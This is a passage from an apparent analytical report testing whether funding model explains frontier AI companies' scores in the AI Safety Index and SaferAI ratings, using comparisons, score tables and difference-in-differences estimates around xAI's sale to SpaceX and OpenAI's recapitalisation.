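In a hypothetical example, ten independent labs and ten divisions all have cautious founders. Parent companies reduce that caution at six of the divisions, and investors reduce it at two of the independent labs. Those that stay cautious score 2, and the others score 1.

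| Culture today | Independent labs | Divisions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still cautious | 8 labs, each scoring 2 | 4 labs, each scoring 2 | 0 |
| No longer cautious | 2 labs, each scoring 1 | 6 labs, each scoring 1 | 0 |
| All labs | Average 1.8 | Average 1.4 | 0.4 |

Funding causes the entire 0.4-point gap. But a researcher who compares only labs with the same culture today would find no gap in either row and wrongly conclude that funding doesn't matter.

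DeepMind's history gives some reason to think this happens. In 2018 the company pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's AI principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google removed those prohibitions in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote, and signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2026. Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for limits on military use, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered Turner. Turner resigned in June and concludes that Google DeepMind "broke its founding promise".

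Hassabis denies that Google changed his values. "We're the same people who we were yesterday," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). Two months later, Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, asked whether he had compromised to build artificial general intelligence. Hassabis said he hadn't, and pointed to a more dangerous world and to capable open models that anyone could already use. Perrigo is sceptical because only a few giant companies own enough computing power to build it, which gives Google leverage over him.

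Independent labs also relaxed their limits on military use, which weakens the case against Google by showing that a lab can do so without a parent company. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that when the Pentagon demanded broad rights to use AI models, OpenAI and xAI accepted terms similar to Google's and only Anthropic refused. Turner also gives no sign that Hassabis opposed the contract, so Hassabis may have changed his mind rather than been overruled by Google.

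Investors can also put pressure on a founding culture. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed freeing its for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control, which its leaders said was necessary to secure more investment. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after critics objected. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. Resignations are a weak measure of culture, though, because only companies that employ safety researchers can lose them.

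DeepMind seems to have kept much of its founding culture under Google, judging by its research output. The Future of Life Institute extended AI Lab Watch's count of each company's technical safety papers relevant to extreme risks. From 2023 to May 2026, Anthropic published 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. The other four companies published none.

More than a decade after the sale, Google DeepMind still looks much more like the two independent labs than like Meta. But its yearly total fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 7 to 20. This could reflect slow change under a parent company, or just Anthropic hiring more people.

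Researchers using the table of missions and funding avoid the problem in the invented example only if they judge founders by what the founders wanted before settling their funding. For DeepMind, that means before January 2014. Moving Google DeepMind to the bottom row because of its Pentagon contract would adjust for something Google may have caused. It would also leave no division in the top row to compare with Anthropic and OpenAI.

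### Country

The five American-owned companies average 1.78, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Mistral, the only European one, scores 0.33. Google DeepMind is based in London, but counting it as European would lower the American average only to 1.73.

Stricter national rules can't explain this order. Mistral operates under the EU's AI law and signed the EU's code of practice. Meta declined to sign the code but scores four times as high. American companies don't always outscore Chinese ones, since xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The highest and lowest scores among American-owned companies differ by 2.01 points, about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

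Rules and habits of disclosure could still explain part of why Chinese companies score lower. Chinese developers must register algorithms and pass security assessments before release, and regulators can fine them up to 5% of turnover. But the Future of Life Institute notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks. China also has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, and three of the four indicators in the Governance & Accountability domain concern whistleblowing. Another indicator concerns a G7 reporting scheme, and China isn't a G7 member.

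The domain grades fit this explanation. In Risk Assessment, which relies heavily on the tests that companies say they ran, all three Chinese companies get an F, while the American-owned companies average 1.78 points. The gap almost disappears in Current Harms, where outside benchmarks supply more of the evidence. There the American-owned companies average 1.48 and the Chinese companies 1.37. Mistral gets an F in both domains, so differences in disclosure probably don't explain its last place.

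### Position at the frontier

Companies with the most capable models have more reason to test them carefully, because the models could do more damage. They also attract more government attention. In summer 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6, after a directive restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. Anthropic and OpenAI are also the two highest scorers in the Index. These interventions could hardly have affected grades based on evidence up to 3 June, but they are a good sign of which companies were at the frontier.

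Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is a rough measure of frontier position, and it exactly matched the top of the White House ranking by Wang and colleagues. Forum members Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also take the first four places in the Index, with an average score of 2.07. The other five companies average 0.64.

Forum membership is partly a safety practice, as well as a measure of how capable a company's models are. Members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities, and the Future of Life Institute included this agreement in the evidence on incident reporting that it gave the panel. We should therefore expect some connection between membership and safety scores.

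xAI fits the frontier explanation poorly. It competes with the leading developers and released Grok 4.5 in the same month that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public, but the panel gave it an F in three of the six domains. Whatever pressure the frontier puts on companies to be careful, xAI seems able to withstand it.

Frontier position, like culture, could be a step between funding and safety. Building the best models takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, which Google can supply to its division. If that money gets a lab to the frontier, and outside scrutiny then makes it more careful, funding has improved its safety. Comparing only frontier labs would miss this effect.

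### Answering the survey

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Index's survey, and they hold the top five places. They average 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't answer. Only one of the 126 possible groups of five companies from the nine is the top five. But this clean split depends on Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud.

Replying probably earns a little credit directly. If reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally, the indicator for replying could change a company's overall score by at most 0.07 points (4.3 divided by ten indicators, then by six domains).

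Survey answers can also affect a company's marks for its whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind has no public policy, but the institute's staff gave it 5.6 out of 10 based on its survey response. Anthropic's published policy earned 5.7. Whistleblowing policy is one of four governance indicators, so even full marks instead of zero would add only 0.18 points to the overall score under equal weighting. Adding the credit for replying brings the total to 0.25 points, a fifth of the gap between companies that answered and those that didn't.

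Other answers feed into other indicators, so the real effect could be larger. Z.ai's results suggest the effect isn't automatic. The company told the institute that it logs all internal use of its models and monitors suspicious outputs live, though it hadn't published a plan to do so. The panel still gave it an F in Existential Safety. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions and got 0 out of 10 for its policy.

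xAI looks at first like a natural experiment. It answered the Winter 2025 survey but not the Summer 2026 one, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. But SpaceX bought the company between the two editions, and reviewers condemned reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images, including of minors. The staff also reused xAI's winter answers when they marked its whistleblowing policy, so its silence didn't cost it all the credit it had earned before.

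Whether a company has a team that writes safety policies might explain both whether it replies to the survey and how it scores. Such a team can fill in the survey, and the panel can grade the policies it writes. If Mistral were persuaded to complete the survey, it still wouldn't have such a team.

### Only three companies help separate these explanations

The next table splits the nine companies into two groups in five different ways. The last two columns show how far independent labs lead divisions within each group, based on unrounded averages. xAI counts as an independent lab without a safety mission.

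| Division of the nine companies | Average of higher-scoring half | Average of the rest | Variation accounted for | Independent labs' lead in higher half | Independent labs' lead in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding model | 1.40 (divisions) | 1.21 (independent labs) | 1% | – | – |
| Safety mission at founding | 2.32 | 0.75 | 85% | +0.46 | −0.51 |
| Frontier Model Forum member | 2.07 | 0.64 | 79% | +0.81 | −0.29 |
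| Answered the survey | 1.83 | 0.58 | 61% | +0.28 | −0.39 |
| American-owned | 1.78 | 0.64 | 51% | +0.20 | −0.31 |

For all four alternatives to funding, independent labs lead in the higher half and trail in the lower half. This is one result repeated, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are always in the higher half, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral are always in the lower half, and only Meta, Z.ai and xAI move between them. The percentages can't be added together for the same reason.

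Z.ai answered the survey and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that didn't answer. xAI is American-owned and scored lower than both. These cases give little support to the idea that answering the survey or having an American owner raises a score by itself.

Meta is the most useful comparison of the three. Like Google DeepMind, it is American-owned, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, answered the survey and can pay for its AI with advertising money. But it had no safety mission at its founding, and it scores 0.69 points lower than Google DeepMind. This is the best evidence in the Index that founding culture matters, though it comes from only one pair of companies. Meta has also improved since Winter 2025, and reviewers saw its attitude to AI risk change after a leadership reshuffle, so a lab's current leaders may matter as much as its founders.

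## Do the ratings measure safety practice or what companies publish?

The ratings mostly measure what companies publish. SaferAI grades only a company's written policy, and most of the Index panel's evidence also comes from company documents. The Future of Life Institute admits that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its practices. If funding affects how much a company publishes, the scores could show a gap between independent labs and Big Tech divisions that are equally careful, or hide a real gap.

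### What the raters can't see

The institute gives security spending as an example. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend to stop thieves from copying their models, so the Index leaves this out. The institute also concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

Leaving out security spending could bias a comparison of companies by funding model, because a rich parent company can easily buy security. If Alphabet's money protects Google DeepMind's models better than Mistral can afford to protect its own, the panel has no way to give Google DeepMind credit for that.

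Some of the Index's scoring counts missing information against a company. The institute's staff rate whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 features, and give 0 if they find no information. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but the staff found no public copy of the policy, so the average of 0.5 they gave Mistral doesn't show how good the policy is.

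SaferAI's ratings depend even more on what companies write down. xAI's rating rose from 0% to 18% between October 2024 and July 2025, according to TIME. SaferAI changed its method in that period, which explains some of the movement in its scores. But its founder, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that at first the companies "weren't even writing down their plans". A company that starts writing them down can gain many points before it changes how it builds or tests a model.

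### Could funding affect what a company publishes?

These methods plausibly favour independent labs. A firm public promise is a legal risk. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Alphabet could easily pay such a fine, but shareholders can also sue a listed company that they think misled them. Alphabet's lawyers may therefore prefer "we may consider pausing" to "we will pause", which would lower its SaferAI score.

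An independent lab may gain more from stronger wording because it has to persuade researchers, customers and investors to choose it over richer rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI also had no public shareholders to worry about when SaferAI and the Index panel graded them.

Anthropic seems to have gained some goodwill this way. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about Anthropic's safety framework, a reader recalls complaining to employees that the company had broken a promise not to advance AI capabilities. The reader says employees replied more than a dozen times that the framework, unlike that vaguer promise, was binding. This is one person's recollection, but it shows how a published policy can help a company answer its critics.

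The argument fits what Campos told TIME in July 2025. He said Google does some good safety research but scored comparatively low because its policies contain few solid commitments. The institute's count of technical safety papers supports his point about research, since Google DeepMind has published nearly as many as Anthropic. But Campos didn't say why Google makes so few commitments, and its lawyers are only one possible reason.

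Whistleblowing policies give better evidence of a disclosure gap, because the institute's staff assess a policy's quality separately from whether it is public. They know Google's unpublished policy mainly from the company's survey answers. It scored only 0.1 less than Anthropic's published policy, but someone who read only public documents would have rated it far lower. Google got full marks for protecting employees who go to the media when other channels fail, while Anthropic got 0. Anthropic got full marks for how easily people can find its policy, and Google got 2.

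Google's case also shows why a missing document is hard to interpret. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card (Fortune, 2025), although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for major new models. Campos called this an "egregious failure". Google may have tested the model thoroughly and not published the results, or it may have tested too little. Caution about making promises can't explain the missing card, because Google had already promised to publish.

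The argument about lawyers is weaker when applied to more companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists which of the twelve published frameworks say when the company would halt its work because of inadequate safeguards. The table groups the frameworks by how their companies are funded, again leaving out G42.

| Condition in the framework | Independent labs | Big Tech divisions |
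|---|---|---|
| When to halt deployment | 3 of 5 (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI) | 5 of 6 (all except NVIDIA) |
| When to halt development | 3 of 5 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic) | 4 of 6 (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA) |

Divisions make slightly more such promises, which suggests that lawyers at large listed companies don't usually block them. In its 2025 framework, Meta stated bluntly that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the danger. But METR recorded only whether a framework contains such conditions, so divisions could still lose points with SaferAI if their wording is vaguer.

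A small bias could change SaferAI's result. Independent labs lead divisions by 3.2 percentage points, about the gain from full marks on two more of the 65 criteria if all criteria counted equally. If cautious drafting lowers each division's score by that much, the lead is not evidence of a difference in safety practice.

Grading by published documents probably lowers the Index grades of some independent labs too. Four of the Index's nine companies have no safety framework, and three of those four (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) are independent. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source work, because customers who download its models can add the safety controls they need. Those controls wouldn't appear in Mistral's own documents. But a customer who wants to misuse a model can add none, so this defence addresses only part of the risk.

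### An indicator that grades ownership

The Index has a more direct problem for studying funding, because it partly grades companies on how they are owned. Its "Company Structure & Mandate" indicator covers a company's legal form, ownership and duties to shareholders. The Future of Life Institute explains that an ordinary for-profit company may have to put shareholder returns first even when its work endangers the public. That reasoning closely resembles the version of the funding-model hypothesis that favours independent labs.

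The evidence the staff gave reviewers reflects this view. Anthropic's entry describes its public benefit purpose and its Long-Term Benefit Trust at length, and OpenAI's describes the nonprofit that controls it. Google DeepMind's entry reads, in full, "For-profit company (part of Google)". Using the overall score to test whether ownership affects safety is therefore partly circular, because the score already reflects ownership.

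Legal form is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. Reviewers read that Anthropic's trust would eventually choose most of the board, but the company's stock market filing four months later suggested that its founders could keep control indefinitely. xAI was still claiming benefit corporation status in court a year after giving it up.

The institute doesn't publish scores for single indicators, so the closest check is to remove the whole Governance & Accountability domain. The table averages the Summer 2026 letter grades with and without that domain. The first column differs from the published scores because the letter grades are rounded.

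| Developer | All six domains | Without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.46 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Without the governance domain, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind narrows from 0.60 to 0.46, so governance accounts for nearly a quarter of the lead. That share overstates the effect of legal structure, because the domain's other three indicators concern whistleblowing. If the four indicators are weighted equally, the one on structure could add at most 0.18 points to a company's overall score.

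The gap between the two groups hardly changes. The divisions' lead falls from 0.23 to 0.19 if xAI counts as an independent lab, and the independent labs' lead stays at 0.08 if it counts as a division. The domain helps Anthropic, but Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI all fail it. The circularity is therefore a good reason to distrust comparisons between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it can't explain the group averages.

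### A pledge to pause, before and after

If the ratings measure what companies do, scores should fall when a company becomes less careful. The recent retreat from promises to pause looks like a good test, because reviewers found it at two independent labs (Anthropic and OpenAI) and two divisions (Google DeepMind and Meta). The best documented case is Anthropic, which published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote the policy in February 2026.

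Anthropic's 2023 policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central clause, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outruns its "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

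Version 3.0 dropped that requirement to pause. About five weeks later, Anthropic clarified that it remained "free to take measures such as pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it, according to the company's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

Williams and Freund compare the old and new versions of the RSP in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The table shows some of the main differences.

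| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks above acceptable levels | Don't train or deploy the model | No promise to stop, but regular public reports on the risks |
| Protecting advanced models from theft by governments | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A model that can replace a junior researcher | Write a case that the risks are acceptable | No such commitment |
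| Current safeguards against biological and chemical weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |

Anthropic's original pledge was weaker than it looked. From the second version on, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression it was a binding promise.

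In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

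The other two reasons were outside Anthropic's control. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so rules binding everyone were unlikely. Some of the future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a study by the American research institute RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

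Williams and Freund also cite the new policy's argument that a lab which paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. They largely accept this, but say Anthropic should then push harder for regulation. They first reacted negatively to the rewritten policy, but came to think that admitting the limits was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

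Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. If they are right, raters who credited the company for its pledge were rewarding a statement that probably would not have affected its behaviour.

### Did the scores change?

Anthropic's overall Index score fell from 2.67 in December 2025 to 2.66 in July 2026, equivalent to a drop of about 0.06 points in a single domain. If the panel had lowered Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade by a full letter and changed nothing else, the overall score would have fallen by 0.17.

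Reviewers criticised the change harshly but still gave Anthropic a B- for its framework, the highest grade in that domain. They may have given it credit for the new risk reports, or raised its grades elsewhere.

Meta's score rose by 0.22 over the same period, even though the Future of Life Institute says the company also backtracked on pausing. Meta published a new framework in April 2026 that covers more risks in more detail, including loss of control over AI systems. It also ran more tests, so part of the rise probably reflects better practice.

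The other two companies are less useful as tests. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, but the framework that reviewers criticised dates from April 2025, so it was already in force for the previous edition. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, but the institute doesn't say exactly when the company's pause commitments lapsed.

These small changes could mean that the scores respond poorly to conduct, but the pledges are an imperfect test of that because Anthropic changed what it promised to do in future and kept its existing safeguards. A panel that judged only current practice could reasonably have left its score alone. If the panel had put a lot of weight on firm commitments, though, it should have lowered the score noticeably, so the overall score doesn't seem to track commitments very closely either.

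SaferAI's ratings seem more sensitive to changes in wording. In May 2025, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic amended a footnote about security. The required protections had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new wording also excluded sophisticated insiders more generally. Anthropic described this in its log as a "minor revision". Campos told TIME that it was "very bad process", and SaferAI lowered the company's score partly because of the change.

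Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had weakened without clear justification. They say that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic publishes such a log, which probably makes its retreats easier to find than those of less open companies. A company could avoid criticism for weakening its commitments by never making a precise one.

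The researchers also found that several companies measure their risks against those of competitors. If each company may relax when another does, standards can fall across the industry without anyone breaking a written rule. The Index reviewers found the same problem in frameworks from both independent labs and divisions of larger companies, which is some reason to think competition has weakened the pledges more than funding has.

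### The case for the ratings

Disclosure is part of safety practice. If a company publishes the instructions it gives its chatbot, outside researchers can check whether the safeguards work as intended. If it publishes its whistleblowing policy, employees know what protection it has promised them, and journalists can notice when it breaks that promise. Google DeepMind may have good private rules, but outsiders have a harder time holding the company to them.

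Written commitments can also lead to better safeguards. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but it fits FAR.AI's July 2026 test, in which the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 held. The commitments may not need to be absolute, since Anthropic now hopes to get the same effect from what it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals.

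Ratings may also make companies more open. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that the growing number of replies "shows that they care". The replies are good evidence that companies care about their grades, but weaker evidence that they care about safety, because answering a survey is much easier than delaying a model.

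Some of the Index's evidence doesn't depend on companies describing themselves. Outside researchers run the benchmarks in the Current Harms domain, and the Index's staff collect news reports and court cases about serious incidents. Meta's whistleblowing rules scored a respectable 4.7 out of 10 for quality, but reviewers marked the company down partly because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach, against a former director who wrote a memoir about Meta.

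Comparing grades in Current Harms and Information Sharing gives a rough test of whether disclosure favours one group. If independent labs score well mainly because they publish more, their lead over divisions should be larger in Information Sharing than in Current Harms. The table uses the Summer 2026 letter grades, and a positive gap means independent labs scored higher.

| Coding of xAI | Gap in Current Harms | Gap in Information Sharing |
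|---|---|---|
| Independent lab | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Big Tech division | +0.32 | +0.18 |

Independent labs do relatively better in Information Sharing if xAI is one of them, and relatively worse if it isn't. The Index therefore does not consistently show that disclosure favours either group, although nine companies are too few to rule this out.

Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by 0.7 points in Current Harms and 0.6 in Information Sharing, so its lead doesn't come only from publishing more. It is less clear that OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind reflects better safety practice. The two companies have the same letter grades in those two domains and in Risk Assessment. OpenAI is ahead only in Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety and Governance & Accountability, where reviewers rely more on written plans, policies and legal structure.

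## Did scores change when a developer's funding changed?

xAI's score in the AI Safety Index fell sharply after SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, but this is weak evidence that the new funding made xAI less careful. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more while its founder was still paying the bills, and xAI had been losing ground to other companies before the sale. OpenAI's governance grade rose after it reorganised in October 2025, but Google DeepMind's rose by slightly more without any reorganisation.

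Following one company over time avoids the main problem with comparing companies. Anthropic and Meta have different founders as well as different funding, so either could explain the gap between their scores. xAI has had the same founder and home country throughout, so its score must have changed because of something else that changed between editions, which could be its funding, its conduct or the Index itself.

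### SpaceX buys xAI

The sale valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*. Investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, so the sale brought xAI little or no new cash. But xAI gained a parent with other sources of income, chiefly the satellite internet service Starlink. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that Starlink brought in nearly 70% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. It also reports that SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion that year and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a rate more than 50% higher than in 2025.

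The same person stayed in charge after the merger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the merger as one between "entities under common control", and Elon Musk held about 85% of SpaceX's votes when it filed to go public. Even if the deal had a real effect, it would therefore be a poor guide to what happens when someone new takes control of a lab.

xAI scored 1.17 in the Winter 2025 edition, which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and 0.65 in Summer 2026.

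### What else changed at xAI

Several other things changed between those two editions. xAI skipped the survey for the first time. The Future of Life Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people, including minors.

The domain grades help to show which of these changes mattered most.

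| Domain | xAI, Winter 2025 | xAI, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D- |
| Current Harms | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential Safety | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D | F |
| Information Sharing | C | D |

The new indicators and the criticism of Grok's images are both in Current Harms, where xAI already had an F. An F covers scores from 0 up to 0.7, so even the largest possible fall within that grade would have lowered the overall score by less than 0.12, but the overall score fell by 0.52. The images may have affected reviewers' views of xAI in other domains, but their effect on the Current Harms score can't explain much of the fall.

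The missed survey probably explains only a little more, because replying adds at most 0.07 points under equal weighting and the staff reused xAI's winter answers about whistleblowing.

xAI's silence could itself be a result of the deal. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares when the survey arrived in April, and companies in that position are often wary of making new public statements. If that is why xAI didn't reply, the lost credit is part of the effect of its new funding. But OpenAI filed its own paperwork for a share sale in June, and it did answer the survey.

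The fall in xAI's Safety Frameworks grade is harder to attribute to SpaceX. xAI last updated its framework on 20 August 2025, so the panel graded the same document in both editions. The underlying score may have fallen only slightly, from just above a grade boundary to just below it.

### Comparing xAI with the other companies

If the panel had simply become stricter, every company's score would have fallen. A difference-in-differences estimate allows for this by subtracting the average change at the other companies from the change at xAI. Seven other companies were in both editions, and their average score fell from 1.61 to 1.50:

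(0.65 − 1.17) − (1.50 − 1.61) = −0.52 + 0.11 = −0.41

So xAI's score fell by 0.41 points more than the others, a bit over one step on the letter scale. That difference is the effect of the deal only if xAI's score would otherwise have changed by the same amount as the average of the other seven. Repeating the calculation for each of the other companies, as if SpaceX had bought it instead, is one way to check whether this assumption is reasonable.

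| Company | Change, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 | Change relative to the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | −0.44 |
| **xAI** | **−0.52** | **−0.41** |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | +0.06 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| Anthropic | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| Meta | +0.22 | +0.44 |

DeepSeek's score fell by a larger percentage than xAI's, and Meta's rose by a larger percentage than xAI's fell. A company picked at random from the eight would therefore have a three in eight chance of showing a change at least as large as xAI's, in either direction. With only eight companies, that probability could not be below one in eight, even if xAI's score had dropped to zero.

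The other seven companies' score changes vary so much that xAI's score would have had to move roughly 0.6 points relative to theirs to stand out by the usual 1-in-20 standard. Few changes in the Index have been that large.

DeepSeek is a good comparison only if its funding stayed the same, and the sources disagree slightly about when its funding changed. On 19 May, Lazarus (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* that DeepSeek had just taken its first outside investment, from the Chinese government. The Information reported that DeepSeek closed the round in mid-June and had until then relied entirely on the wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

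Even the earlier date is only about two weeks before the Index team stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, which is too little time for new investors to change how DeepSeek tests its models. Most of them also got very little power. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, they invested through a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year wait before they can sell. Only a state-backed AI fund invested directly and kept its votes. The new money is therefore very unlikely to have caused DeepSeek's fall.

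xAI and DeepSeek also lost points in similar places. Both fell from a D to an F in Governance & Accountability, and both dropped a full letter in Information Sharing. Z.ai's governance grade fell from a D to an F too. Whatever made the panel harsher on the governance of these three companies, SpaceX owned only one of them.

### xAI was already falling behind

A difference-in-differences estimate is more convincing if the company was keeping pace with the others before the event, and xAI was not. Between Summer 2025 and Winter 2025, when xAI was still raising its own money, its score fell by 0.06 while the other six companies in both editions gained 0.29 on average. xAI therefore lost 0.35 points relative to the others in the half-year before the deal, and 0.41 in the period that included it. If xAI would have lost another 0.35 points without the deal, the deal accounts for only about 0.06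 of the 0.41.

That may be too generous to SpaceX, because large rises at DeepSeek and Z.ai pushed up the earlier average. Scores at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are steadier. Relative to those three alone, xAI lost 0.25 points before the deal and 0.48 in the next period. The extra loss of about 0.23 points is still well within the range of ordinary movement.

xAI's score rose relative to other companies' scores after an earlier merger. SpaceX dates xAI's purchase of the social network X, another Musk company, to March 2025. xAI's score rose from 0.75 in December 2024 to 1.23 in Summer 2025, about 0.20 more than the average rise at the other five companies. Both mergers joined xAI to a Musk company with its own revenue, but xAI's relative score fell after the later one. The institute revised its indicators between the December 2024 and Summer 2025 editions, so the rise is no stronger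 evidence than the later fall.

### OpenAI's recapitalisation

OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 is a different kind of test because it changed the company's legal form and how it shares its value with investors, but left the same nonprofit in control. Previously, the nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm that capped what investors and employees could earn, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. After the reorganisation, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion in a new public benefit corporation and stood to receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company.

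A few months earlier, in its Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to keep its nonprofit controls strong to guard against financial pressure. OpenAI had already dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's control. The recapitalisation could still have weakened the nonprofit in practice, as critics feared, or it could have made raising money easier without changing much else.

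OpenAI's overall score rose from 2.10 in Summer 2025 to 2.31 in Winter 2025, then fell to 2.28 in Summer 2026. The winter rise of 0.21 was slightly smaller than the average rise of 0.25 at the other six companies. The winter panel's evidence closed on 8 November, only weeks after the reorganisation, so the panel could judge the design of the new structure but not how OpenAI behaved under it.

The governance grades are a more direct place to look for an effect.

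| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C- | C- |
| Meta | D- | D | D+ |
| xAI | C- | D | F |
| Z.ai | D+ | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D | F |

OpenAI's governance grade rose by 0.6 points after the recapitalisation, from a C- to a C+. Grades at the other six companies rose or fell by 0.55 points on average, with Google DeepMind gaining 0.7 points and Anthropic losing a full point. OpenAI's change was therefore about as large as usual, which is not enough to conclude that the new structure improved its grade.

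The Future of Life Institute moved its lobbying indicator out of the Index's governance domain after Summer 2025, which might explain much of this. In the winter edition, the institute told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reduce their lobbying against state safety laws, and praised Anthropic for its relative support for such laws. Taking lobbying out of governance should therefore have helped OpenAI and Google DeepMind and hurt Anthropic, and their grades moved in those directions.

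Reviewers said that a public benefit corporation was better than an ordinary for-profit company. But OpenAI wasn't an ordinary for-profit company before October 2025, so we can't tell from this whether they preferred its new structure to its old one.

OpenAI's governance grade then fell from a C+ to a C, although the institute's staff recorded no change in its structure since the winter edition. The new evidence included OpenAI's dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, though the company gave a different reason for the dismissal. Events like this affect the grade whatever the company's legal form.

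### Grades that moved without a change in funding

Anthropic's governance grade is the clearest sign of how much noise there is in the Index, meaning movement that doesn't reflect a change at the company. The grade went from A- to B- to B, while the Future of Life Institute recorded the same company structure throughout. The grade fell by a full point in the winter edition, even though the institute listed governance as an area where Anthropic had improved because it had shared more about its whistleblowing policy.

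Some of the later rise probably reflects a real improvement, since Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy before the Summer 2026 edition. But a full-point fall in a domain where the company seems to have improved is larger than OpenAI's rise after it reorganised its whole business. The fall would take about 0.17 points off Anthropic's overall score.

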